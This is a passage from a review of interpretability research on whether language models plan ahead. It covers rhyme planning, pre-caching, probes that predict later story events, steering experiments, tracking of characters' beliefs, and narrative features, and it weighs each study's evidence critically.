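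### Memory of a rhyme, or a plan for one

A more basic difficulty is that an intervention can change the rhyme without changing a plan. Suppose a researcher edits the prompt so that the first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright". Any model that can rhyme will then tend to write a different ending. That wouldn't be evidence of planning, because the model was given a different line to rhyme with.

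Changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line may amount to editing the prompt. Ma and Rui give five examples of successful patches at that word, and four were in layers 0 to 2. A hidden state that early contains little beyond the word itself, so replacing it is almost the same as replacing the word in the prompt. Steering at the last word also tended to work best in the earlier layers.

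Maar and colleagues reason that if changing an early position alters the later rhyme in a predictable way, that position must hold a planning representation. But the rhyme would also change predictably if the position held only a record of how the first line sounded. Such a record limits which words can end the next line, whereas planning means selecting one of those words or at least beginning to prepare for them. A model could store the sound of "fear" throughout the line and choose "appear" only at the end.

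The dispute is partly about definitions. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as an early representation of *properties* of the later word, and its rhyme sound is one such property. By that definition, a model plans forward if it remembers a sound that later controls the rhyme. Jacopin would say that the same model improvises if it chooses the word only when it reaches the word's position in the line.

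Intervening at the newline only partly answers the objection. Jacopin points out that copying a newline state from an unrelated poem could also carry over that poem's whole context, so he used pairs of poems that differed only in one rhyme word. Even then, the copied state may record only the sound of a word the model has already read. The same applies to the newline state in Gemma 3 27B.

When steering changes the words leading up to the rhyme, the effect is harder to explain as memory of the first line. If steering towards "-ight" makes the model write "bathed in a golden", and those words favour "light" even without the first line, the model has used the sound before it needed the rhyme. Steering may still have altered the model's record of the first line, but the model then planned from that altered record.

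Switching between two words that share a rhyme is another good test. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the required sound stayed the same when suppressing "rabbit" led Haiku to write "habit". A changed memory of that sound can't explain the new word, or the change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" before it. In the closest test on open models, Maar and colleagues tried to switch between "light" and "night", but the effect was smaller than that of switching rhyme families. The best evidence for a plan that goes beyond memory of the sound therefore comes from Haiku, and mostly from a single couplet.

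### What counts as planning

Whether a model counts as planning depends heavily on the standard used. By the loosest standard, a model processing Hanna and Ameisen's example "The capital of Texas is Austin" is planning if a probe can read "Austin" from the hidden state at "Texas". Ma and Rui call a position "planning-compatible" if the later word can be decoded there much better than elsewhere, but they don't treat this as proof that the model uses the information.

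A stricter standard requires the early state to cause the later word. The Texas example could also meet this standard, and Ma and Rui apply a similar one when they identify a "causally active planning site".

The strictest standard also requires the early state to influence the words in between. The Texas example doesn't meet this standard because the capital doesn't affect the word "is", while "an accountant" does because the noun influences the choice of "an". Hanna and Ameisen defend this requirement by arguing that planning means working out the steps towards a goal, and that a representation of the goal alone doesn't show that a model has done this.

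Researchers who accept the strictest standard still apply it differently. Nainani and colleagues require the words in between to change when they suppress a feature, but they don't check whether the original words prepared for the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen require the words in between to suit the planned word. Maar and colleagues count it as backward planning whenever the model uses the early representation to choose those words, and call the planning "successful" only when the words make the goal more likely. In the larger Qwen models, steering changed the middle of the line, but the changes mostly didn't prepare for the new rhyme. This could be unsuccessful backward planning by Maar and colleagues' definitions, while Hanna and Ameisen count it as evidence against strong backward planning.

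The strictest standard can also miss real plans. A model might choose "night" at the newline and then write a line that would suit almost any ending. It would have planned its rhyme in the ordinary sense, but the wording would not show it. Failing to find backward planning is therefore weak evidence that the model chose the word late.

### Useful now or useful later

A model may hold information about later text because it computed something only for later use, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, or because it computed something immediately useful that also helps later, which they call breadcrumbs. Pre-caching is possible because attention connects each token to earlier positions, so during ordinary training an error at one token also adjusts the computations at those positions.

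The researchers measured the cost of blocking that signal, which they call "myopic" training, as

myopia gap = prediction error of the myopic model − prediction error of the ordinary model

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model receives a random number at each position, and at some positions it must add up the sines of multiples of the previous ten numbers. Calculating the sine for the current number doesn't help at that position, but it saves work later. Probes showed that ordinary models calculated it in advance, and these models had an error below 0.1. The myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

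On ordinary text the gap was much smaller. A model the size of GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A control that could use only the current token had an error of 5.33, so myopic training lost only about 6% of the benefit of context. The gap grew with model size, but the larger models had ordinary training before myopic training, so their results don't show what a model trained myopically from the start would learn.

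Rofin and colleagues later trained tiny models on children's stories and found a far larger gap between myopic and ordinary training, with errors of 3.29 and 2.53 respectively. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't seem to require pre-caching. A feature that tracks how far into the story a token comes depended partly on pre-caching.

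The two studies also blocked the training signal at slightly different points. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the weights that attention uses to read earlier positions. The block that Rofin and colleagues describe prevents this too, which may explain some of the larger gap.

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in which Jacopin found no rhyme plan. They switched off one feature at a time and calculated

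pre-caching score = total change in predictions for later tokens ÷ change in the prediction for the next token

If switching off a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later predictions by 0.3 in total, its score is 3. The features most useful for predicting text up to five tokens ahead tended to have low scores, meaning they mainly affected the next token. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But the evidence comes from general text, and a couplet's rhyme is usually more than five tokens away.

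How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation before its first output token shared with each later token. With an artificial grammar, the shared information was mostly about the next few tokens, but in path-finding tasks it extended to later ones. The models also kept information about correct continuations they did not produce, much as Haiku had "habit" active while it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". These measurements don't show whether the models used the information.

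Evidence for breadcrumbs doesn't count against backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen treat a representation of "accountant" as a clear case of planning, even though it helps the model choose "an" as the next token and so is useful immediately. In Haiku, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like" three words before the rhyme, so they too were useful before the model wrote "rabbit". Conversely, storing "Austin" at "Texas" would be pre-caching if it didn't help predict "is", but it wouldn't be backward planning.

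## Predicting later story events from hidden states

In a couplet, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the newline, but a turning point in a story may be one sentence or several pages away, and the earlier text seldom determines what it will be. Researchers have trained probes on hidden states to predict a new character, the topic of the next paragraph or the type of the next event before the model writes it. Most of these studies don't test whether the model uses the information the probes find.

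### An animal one sentence ahead

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked how much of an answer can be predicted from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They trained small probes to predict six properties of the whole answer, including its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, and the animal that would appear in a story.

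In the researchers' story task, which Hanna and Ameisen later borrowed, a model continued a story with one sentence that included an animal. For example, after an opening about a big car named Dependable, the model wrote that the car met "a chatty parrot" on the highway. They dropped answers that named the animal in the first two words, because a probe could get those right by predicting the next token. For each model, they kept equal numbers of answers for the four most common animals, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

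The probes did better than guessing in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even when the researchers trained them on one collection of stories and tested them on another. In a further test with models of up to 72 billion parameters, prediction improved with size within each model family but not across families.

However, guessing is a weak baseline. If a story opens beside a pond, a frog is a likely character, and a probe that detected only the pond would score above 25%. Testing on a second collection of stories doesn't remove this problem, because frogs are likely in its pond stories too.

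Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the answer, up to the word before the animal. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this pattern as the model outlining its answer, turning to local wording and then returning to the outline. But the text alone could explain the final rise, since "chatty" already suggests a parrot. The dip could mean that the model stores the information in a different form mid-sentence, where probes trained earlier can't read it well. The researchers leave open whether these representations influence what the model writes.

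When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the hidden state that the probe reads with one from another prompt, the model seldom switched to that prompt's animal. The replacement controlled the first word of the answer, so the model started its sentence as it would have for the other prompt. But in more than 70% of cases, it still introduced its original animal.

Llama-3-8B, the only model that both studies tested, responded to the replacement more often than the Qwen3 models did, but still rarely.

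### The next paragraph at a paragraph break

A paragraph break, like the newline in a couplet, is a natural place to look for information about what comes next. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit et al., 2024) reported that copying the hidden states at a paragraph break into another context carried over information about the following paragraph. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) then measured how much information the break contains.

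The experiments mainly used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and converted its hidden states at the paragraph break to text in two ways. The first method inserted the saved states into a fresh copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it write. The second trained a linear map from the states to the vector that a separate text autoencoder would assign to the coming paragraph, then decoded the predicted vector into words.

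The researchers compared the results with the paragraph the model had actually written, using a similarity score between text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). A model with a blank prompt scored 0.20, and one given all the preceding text scored 0.82. The fresh copy scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the break holds roughly as much information about the paragraph as those five tokens do.

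Most of that information concerns the topic. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with supporting facts. The fresh copy's paragraphs were in a related field less often (43%) but shared such details more often (15%).

The hidden states may contain little beyond what the user had asked for. The researchers built their prompts from educational web pages, and each prompt gave a title and a list of topics to cover, so a hidden state that encoded only the request would often point to the right field. The same concern applies to their attempt to decode an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the real one's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even basic details with it in only 24%.

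In a separate experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues tested when information about the next paragraph appears. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and decoded the hidden states at each token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe this as planning just in time.

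Maar and colleagues could steer a rhyme at the newline in this model, so the model seems to gather information at line breaks in both verse and prose. But the decoding method uses only one token at a time, so it would miss information about the second topic that was spread over several earlier tokens or stayed in the prompt until the model used it.

Pochinkov and colleagues count content as planned if a decoder can extract it from the model's hidden states before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen reject this loose standard.

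### Counting in events

Jung and colleagues looked beyond topics to the events of complete stories. They tested four open models: OLMo 3.1 (32B, from the Allen Institute for AI), Qwen3.5 (27B), Gemma 4 (31B) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24B). Each model wrote 500 stories in response to the prompt "Write a long story". The researchers switched off the reasoning modes of Qwen and Gemma, which could otherwise have written out a plan first.

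GPT-6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, then marked the main events in all 2,000 stories. An event had to change the situation in a meaningful way, which excluded description, minor actions and intermediate steps. After marking the events, GPT-6 Sol labeled each one as a change within a character, between characters (a "social" event) or in the story world. An event could have several labels. For example, "Marren discovered the hidden key and took it with her" is one event that changes both what Marren knows and where the key is.

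This produced 23,355 events, or about 12 per story. About 58% changed the story world, 55% changed something within a character, and 26% were social.

Measuring distance in tokens would have been misleading because pacing differs between the models' stories. The average gap between events ranged from 220 characters in one model's stories to 661 in another's, so a point 100 tokens ahead might fall before the next event in one story and after it in another. Counting events avoids this problem because "two events ahead" always means the second development from now.

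To check the labels, three people read 30 of the OLMo stories. They judged 270 passages that GPT-6 Sol had marked as events and 138 that it had not, without knowing which were which. At least two of the three agreed that 92% of the marked passages were events. They also accepted as events 5% of the unmarked passages that were plainly background and 29% of those that described minor actions or changes, so the line between events and minor actions is somewhat fuzzy.

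The researchers measured agreement on the three labels with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Depending on the label, the average kappa between GPT-6 Sol and individual readers ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, while kappa among the readers ranged from 0.55 to 0.59. GPT-6 Sol's labels therefore matched the readers' about as well as the readers' labels matched one another, at least for OLMo's stories.

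### How far ahead the probes could predict

Jung and colleagues saved the hidden state at the end of each event and trained linear probes to predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. They used 300 stories per model for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. No story appeared in more than one group.

They scored the probes by average precision. Suppose a probe ranks four points in a story by how likely a social event is to come next, and social events really follow the points it ranked first and third. At the first correct point, one out of one is right. At the second, two out of three are right. The score is the average:

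average precision = (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83

A perfect ranking scores 1. A predictor that gives every point the same probability scores the base rate, which here is 0.5 because half the points precede a social event. The table shows scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels, and includes two predictors that use only the text.

| Model | Base rate | Text so far, as a whole | Text so far, in averaged chunks | Hidden states | Events ahead at which hidden states reliably beat the base rate |
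|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 1 to 5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.575 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 1 to 7, and 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.754 | 1 to 9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.656 | 1 to 4, and 6 |

In all four models, the probes predicted event types better than the base rate for at least the next four events. Accuracy generally fell with distance. In Gemma, the advantage over the base rate shrank from 0.28 for the next event to 0.16 for the fourth and 0.06 for the ninth. The exact limits in the last column are unreliable because fewer stories are long enough to include distant events. At the greatest distances, each model had only 5 to 12 test stories.

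Social events were the least common but could be among the easiest to predict. Gemma's score on them was 0.67 against a base rate of 0.28, while Mistral's was only 0.40 against 0.25.

### What the text alone gives away

An early quarrel in a story makes a social event likely several steps later, whether or not the model has already planned one. Predictions can therefore beat the base rate without any knowledge of what the model will do.

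The order of events in a typical story also helps predict what comes next. One of the supporting predictors in Jung and colleagues' study used only the number of sentences and tokens written so far. It scored 0.59 on Gemma's next events, well above the base rate of 0.47, so Gemma's stories seem to follow a fairly regular pattern.

The two main text predictors were given much more information. For the first, the researchers used a Google embedding model to convert the whole story so far into a vector. For the second, they split the text at the ends of events, converted each chunk and averaged the vectors. They trained the same kind of probe on these vectors as on the hidden states, with the same stories and targets.

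Hidden states predicted the next event better than both text predictors in every model. The margin over the better text predictor was 0.09 in OLMo, 0.08 in Gemma and Mistral, and 0.04 in Qwen. However, that text predictor alone achieved most of the hidden states' gain over the base rate, between 57% and 81% depending on the model.

From the second event onwards, the hidden states had no reliable advantage in any model and sometimes did worse. At six events ahead in Gemma, they scored 0.04 below the better text predictor. Being able to predict event types four or more events ahead therefore does not specifically support the idea that models plan that far, because the same result would be expected if they had only kept track of the story so far.

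The advantage for the next event shows that a linear probe can find the information more easily in the model's hidden states than in a general-purpose summary of the text. The model computes those states entirely from the preceding text, so a sufficiently good reader could work out the same information from that text.

A better summary of the text might predict later events as well as the hidden states do. In three of the four models, a predictor that saw only the last three sentences did better than either of the main text predictors. In Qwen, it reduced the hidden states' advantage to about 0.03. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested stronger text predictors.

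If the advantage is real, the model might have selected the next event, or it might have started computing the next sentence, which often leads into that event. The second possibility would be closer to what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs than to a plan for the plot.

The accuracy of any such predictor is also limited because the researchers sampled each story with some randomness, so the event that followed was only one of several the model might have written. If a quarrel and a storm were equally likely, a probe could detect this correctly and still be scored wrong half the time. Sampling many continuations from each point would help estimate how likely each event was, but the study recorded only one.

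### Steering a story towards social events

To see whether the information could affect the plot, Jung and colleagues turned the probe for the next social event into a steering direction. They added this direction to the hidden state at one layer, starting at the last token of the prompt and continuing at every token of the story:

new state = old state ± k × s × direction

Here, s is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary hidden states along the direction, and k sets the strength. At k = 1, the change is about as large as the usual difference between two stories. The researchers tried six strengths from 1 to 32, with 100 OLMo stories in each condition.

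At k = 16, pushing towards social events raised their average share of a story's events from 39% to 57%, an increase of 17 percentage points. Pushing the other way lowered it to 15%, a fall of 24 points. The average number of social events per story rose from 3.6 to 4.6 with the first push and fell to 1.4 with the second. Doubling the strength of the push increased the changes in share to 26 points up and 33 points down.

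Steering with a random direction of the same length also lowered the social share, by about 7 points at k = 16, so some of this effect was not specific to the direction. The steered stories still differed clearly from the randomly steered ones in both directions.

Pushing towards social events at k = 16 also affected other kinds of events. The share that changed the story world fell by 10 points, and the share that changed something within a character fell by 7. Since one event can have several labels, an increase in one kind doesn't automatically reduce the others.

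At k = 32, the writing began to deteriorate. Of the 100 stories pushed towards social events, 8 contained disruptive repetition, 5 were incoherent or off task, and 7 contained no events. Some stories had more than one of these problems. The researchers assigned stories without events a social share of zero, which reduced the measured effect.

The strengths that worked were far outside OLMo's normal range: the model would be unlikely to produce a change anywhere near 16 standard deviations along that direction by itself. At k = 4 and below, neither the upward nor the downward push had a reliable effect compared with no steering, and at k = 8 only the downward push did. The probe may have found a direction connected with relationships in general, which has a strong effect when exaggerated but little influence on ordinary writing.

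The Gemma results show even more clearly that good prediction doesn't guarantee control. Gemma's probes had the highest scores of the four models, but in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength raised the social share in one direction and lowered it in the other. Strengths (k) of up to 4 had no reliable effect. At k = 8, both directions lowered the share, and most of the stories degenerated. At k = 16 and above, every steered story was incoherent and contained no recognisable events.

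A different layer or a strength between 4 and 8 might have worked better in Gemma. The researchers chose OLMo for the main experiment because the pilot had succeeded there, and the main experiment's 100 random seeds include all 30 from the pilot. The main result is therefore not an independent replication of the pilot.

Even the successful experiment can't show that OLMo plans its next event. The researchers steered the model throughout the story, so the steering could have acted like an instruction to write about relationships. To test planning, they would have to change the hidden state at the end of one event and see whether the next event changed as expected.

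### Whether a model settles its ending early

Predicting an ending, a twist or the identity of a murderer would test long-range planning better than predicting a broad event type, because a writer who knows the murderer can plant clues and false leads from the start. No one seems to have published a study that looks for such a decision in a model's hidden states before the story reveals it. The available evidence comes from what models write when they continue the same story many times.

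Sampling several continuations of the same text can test whether a model's hidden states already determine who the murderer is. Restarting the model from that text reproduces the same hidden states. If those states firmly picked out the gardener, most continuations should reveal the gardener as the murderer. If the continuations name different people, the states can't have settled the question, although they may make one suspect more likely than the others.

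For a 2025 paper on detective fiction in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, researchers instructed models to write a detective story, one paragraph at a time, with a false suspect and a final revelation. They then sampled new continuations from different points in the story. In most cases, the continuations did not converge on the real culprit before the revelation.

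The exceptions would be worth studying. In one story by Llama-3.1-70B, the continuations converged on the culprit before a direct prediction did. Something in the text had already steered the model towards that suspect, perhaps an early commitment or a clue that the predictor had missed.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a finer version of the test for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token of an answer, they substituted other likely tokens, sampled many completions and recorded the outcome of each. For one factual question, the completions most often named the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until a single token switched nearly all of them to Mia Sara.

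Some switches are unsurprising, since "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" should lead to different stories. But Bigelow and colleagues suggest that if the choice between "a" and "the" decided whether Billy's story became science fiction, the model probably hadn't planned the outcome. They found such switches in GPT-3.5 at unexpected tokens, including punctuation marks. That model is several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

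*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) contrasts a writer with a model, using *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which Charles Dickens left unfinished when he died. Dickens may have had a particular ending in mind. The paper treats a story-writing model as a distribution over possible endings, so even a reader who knew that distribution perfectly couldn't say which ending the model would have produced.

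They also found that models struggle with fair play, in which the clues allow a careful reader to solve the mystery but mislead a careless one. The models' solutions were often surprising or coherent, but seldom both. A writer who chooses the culprit late would likely have the same problem, because it is hard to plant clues about a murderer who hasn't been chosen yet. This is only indirect evidence that models choose late, since a model could also choose a culprit early and plant the clues badly.

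A study of hidden states would need to know how much the text had already given away. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) offers one way to measure this. At each sentence, a language model reads the story so far and predicts the ending 100 times:

no-rate = number of predictions that don't match the real ending ÷ 100

If 85 of 100 predictions are wrong, the no-rate is 0.85 and the ending is still well hidden. It would be useful to add a predictor trained on the same model's other stories. Wagner and colleagues point out that if a model keeps writing similar stories, an experienced reader can identify the culprit even when a story doesn't give enough clues. A probe trained on hundreds of those stories could learn to do the same.

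The best places to look for an early commitment are therefore points where a model's continuations agree on the culprit but text-only predictors still can't identify that person. Researchers could copy the hidden states at such a point into a version of the story with a different culprit. If the model then adjusted its clues and revealed the original culprit, that would be evidence of planning over a whole plot.

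## How models represent characters, events and narrative form

A model that writes a detective story also has to keep track of what has already happened, such as which characters saw the gardener take the key. Tracking is easier to study than planning because the text determines the right answer. The two abilities are different, since a model could follow every character in a story it reads without planning the ending of any story it writes. Most research on tracking has tested models on reading. Only the work on emotions and on narrative form also changed what a model wrote.

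### What Bob believes the bottle contains

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to trace how a model answers questions about characters' beliefs. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the right answer is "beer". For the cup, it is "unknown", because the instructions say that characters know only about actions they performed or saw. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer for the cup becomes "coffee".

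Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of such questions correctly when the story didn't mention who could see whom, and 92% when it did. Many smaller models did badly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% and 31%.

The experiments suggest that the larger model finds the answer in four steps:

1. While reading, it marks Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee get markers for "second".
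2. At the word "beer", it stores the markers for Bob and the bottle alongside the marker for the first drink.
3. At the end of the question, attention searches for the position that holds the markers for both Bob and the bottle, and brings back "first drink".
4. Another search finds the word with that marker, "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. In one experiment, they asked a question whose right answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. They then took the hidden state from the end of a different prompt, where the answer was "tea", the first drink, and copied it to the end of the original prompt. After layer 56, this made the model answer "tea", so the copied state held the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which a state that simply made "tea" more likely could not have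 done. At those layers, the copied state seems to have represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

To test how the model handles visibility, the researchers copied hidden states from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which that character can't. Copying the states at the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the states at the question worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to copy both. This is what we would expect if the model looks up the visibility sentence between those layers, because a lookup fails when only one end of it has changed. The stories had just two characters, so the researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookup retrieves.

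They found similar layer ranges with stories from BigToM, a more varied test of reasoning about beliefs, but could repeat only some of their experiments on it. In every experiment, the model answered questions about a given story. A model could use the same lookups to write Bob's next line of dialogue, but they didn't test this.

The larger Qwen models handle rhyme similarly, retrieving the sound of the first line only when it is needed for the second. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models store facts where attention can retrieve them, instead of working out every answer in advance, because later questions are unpredictable.

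### Separating belief from reality

Characters can also hold false beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

The researchers searched for small sets of directions in the hidden states that changed the model's answer when copied from one text to another. The directions that controlled its answer about the colour in Anna's belief also controlled its answer about the real colour, with about 90% of their full effect. The model therefore seems to store both colours in the same format, and these directions don't record which one is only a belief.

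A separate set of directions, at the last word of the question, selects between the real colour and the colour Anna believes the object to be. The researchers took these directions from a text about a belief about a different object and colour, and inserted them into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model switched to the colour in Anna's belief every time, and never gave the colour from the other text.

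Such a swap might make the model use a mechanism it doesn't normally use. To check, the researchers removed the selecting directions without inserting anything. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size did not change the answers. This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions in ordinary reading, though only for a few sentence templates.

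The study also found that a probe at the colour word in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the directions that control the answer at that word don't distinguish the two sentences, so the main mechanism doesn't use this information.

Probes had found signs of this separation earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Zhu and colleagues used the attention heads of two 7B models to decode a protagonist's belief and the true state of the world separately. Later work found that the representation of the true state was fairly stable, but that of characters' beliefs shifted with prompt changes that shouldn't matter.

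Larger models were better at tracking what a character could have seen. In tests by Steele and colleagues, three 7B models passed, while three 3B models were unreliable or tended to repeat the last colour mentioned. Some of the mechanisms may exist in much smaller models. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports separate attention heads for reasoning about beliefs in the Pythia family. Adjusting these heads produced a net gain of 15.3% on belief questions in the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 1.6% from a hint in the prompt. In the 2.8B model, the gain from adjusting the heads was 3.5%.

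### Feelings and possessions

Models' representations of characters' feelings seem to be less tied to individual characters. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for each one, such as "desperate" or "calm".

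These vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain. The vectors' activity changed as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous and kept the rest of the message the same.

However, the vectors don't track any particular character's emotions. In a scene with a grieving widow and a cheerful neighbour, the "sad" vector would be active wherever sadness was relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever was feeling it. The model could still recover how the widow felt by attending to the earlier words about her.

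Steering with the emotion vectors made Claude write text expressing the matching emotion, so the vectors affect writing as well as reading. This doesn't show that Claude decides how a character will feel before writing a scene. The researchers focused mainly on how the vectors influence Claude's own behaviour as an assistant.

The closest causal work on tracking possessions uses abstract reshuffling instead of stories. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of objects after a series of rearrangements. In a story version, Ana might hold a key, Ben a map and Cleo a ring. Ana and Ben swap, then Ben and Cleo swap. Ana now has the map, Ben the ring and Cleo the key.

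The models combined neighbouring rearrangements and then combined the results. Patching and probing showed no sign that they updated this list after each swap, as a human reader probably would. In the example, the two swaps amount to a single rule, by which Ana gets Ben's object, Ben gets Cleo's and Cleo gets Ana's. A model can compute that rule without information about who started with what, and eight swaps need only three rounds of combining.

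As a shortcut, some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. The method a model learned varied between training runs, largely by chance. The researchers trained the models on this task, so the results show what such networks can learn, but a model keeping track of a ring in a novel may use a different method.

### When a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

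A model that tracks characters should detect when one acts out of character. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on human readers. In the title example, Mary orders a cheeseburger after the story says she is a vegetarian. The coherent version leaves out the conflict but keeps the same sentence about the order, so any difference in how a model processes that sentence must come from the earlier text.

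All six open models in the study gave the critical sentences a lower probability in the incoherent stories than in the coherent ones. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the critical sentence distinguished the two versions with 80% to 96% accuracy (chance is 50%). By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%.

The models did much worse at rating each story's coherence out of 7. Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Even the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, separated them by only 1.66 points. Models that reasoned before answering still made mistakes, and sometimes reported contradictions that weren't there. For example, one flagged a man's extra workouts before and after his walks as odd.

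Despite the fall in probe accuracy, information about the contradiction may remain at the cheeseburger sentence, where attention could still retrieve it, as it retrieves "beer" in the restaurant story. The poor ratings suggest that the models often fail to retrieve this information or to connect it with the question.

The probes may also have detected surprise instead of incoherence. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is unexpected, but a good plot twist is also unexpected, and the story stays coherent. The researchers acknowledge that they would have needed coherent stories with equally unexpected events to separate surprise from incoherence.

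The models were more sensitive to clashes with a setting, such as wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than to characters who acted against their traits. Human reading times showed no significant difference between the two kinds of story. Perhaps the models rely more on general knowledge about restaurants than on what they have read about a character in a particular story. The finding is tentative because the study used only 10 setting stories and 15 trait stories. The study covered only reading, and the researchers didn't change any hidden states to see whether the models used what the probes detected.

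### Labelling the words of *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, tested whether BERT, an older model designed to analyse text rather than write it, represents the basic elements of a story. They labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A probe trained on BERT's hidden states predicted 94% of the labels correctly, compared with 47% for a control probe trained on random numbers with the same spread.

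This comparison overstates the probe's performance, because 70% of the labels were "others" and a predictor that always chose "others" would also have easily beaten the control. The probe correctly identified an average of 83% of the examples in each of the five categories.

Grammar is a bigger problem. About 60% of the character labels belong to pronouns and another 19% to proper nouns, so a probe that recognised only parts of speech could find most characters. The control can't rule this out, because random numbers contain no grammar. Bei and colleagues leave a comparison with a predictor based on parts of speech to future work. The evidence on causality is especially thin, with only 25 examples, 11 of them the word "for". The study therefore gives little reason to think that BERT represents narrative separately from vocabulary and grammar, and it didn't test whether BERT uses the information.

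### Switching off narrative features

A causal test of narrative form comes from Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*. They studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored how narrative a text is as

narrativity = (agency + event sequence + world) ÷ 3

Each part is scored from 1 to 5. Agency is high when one or two characters appear throughout the passage. Event sequence is high when a reader could easily insert "then" between the sentences, and world is high when the reader can picture the events happening in one coherent place. A passage with scores of 5, 4 and 3 has a narrativity of 4.

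Three language models scored the narrativity of 13,530 passages from 18 genres, ranging from fairy tales to legal contracts. The researchers then measured how active each attention head, neuron and sparse-autoencoder feature was in each passage, and selected those whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or higher. In Llama, they selected 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features (about 0.1% of all features).

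To see whether the models used these components, the researchers ablated each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 394 other passages, which people had scored for narrativity. The table gives the correlation between a passage's narrativity score and how much worse the predictions became. A value near 1 means that ablation worsened predictions more for more narrative passages.

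| Model | Selected heads | Selected neurons | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −.01 | .84 | .83 | .01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | .13 | .65 | .86 | .07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .27 | .65 | .84 | .04 |

This result is partly expected, because the researchers chose features that are more active in narrative passages, and removing a feature should do the most harm where it is most active. Random features are a weak control because they have no such bias. A stricter control would remove features chosen for something that merely accompanies narrative, such as the past tense or personal pronouns.

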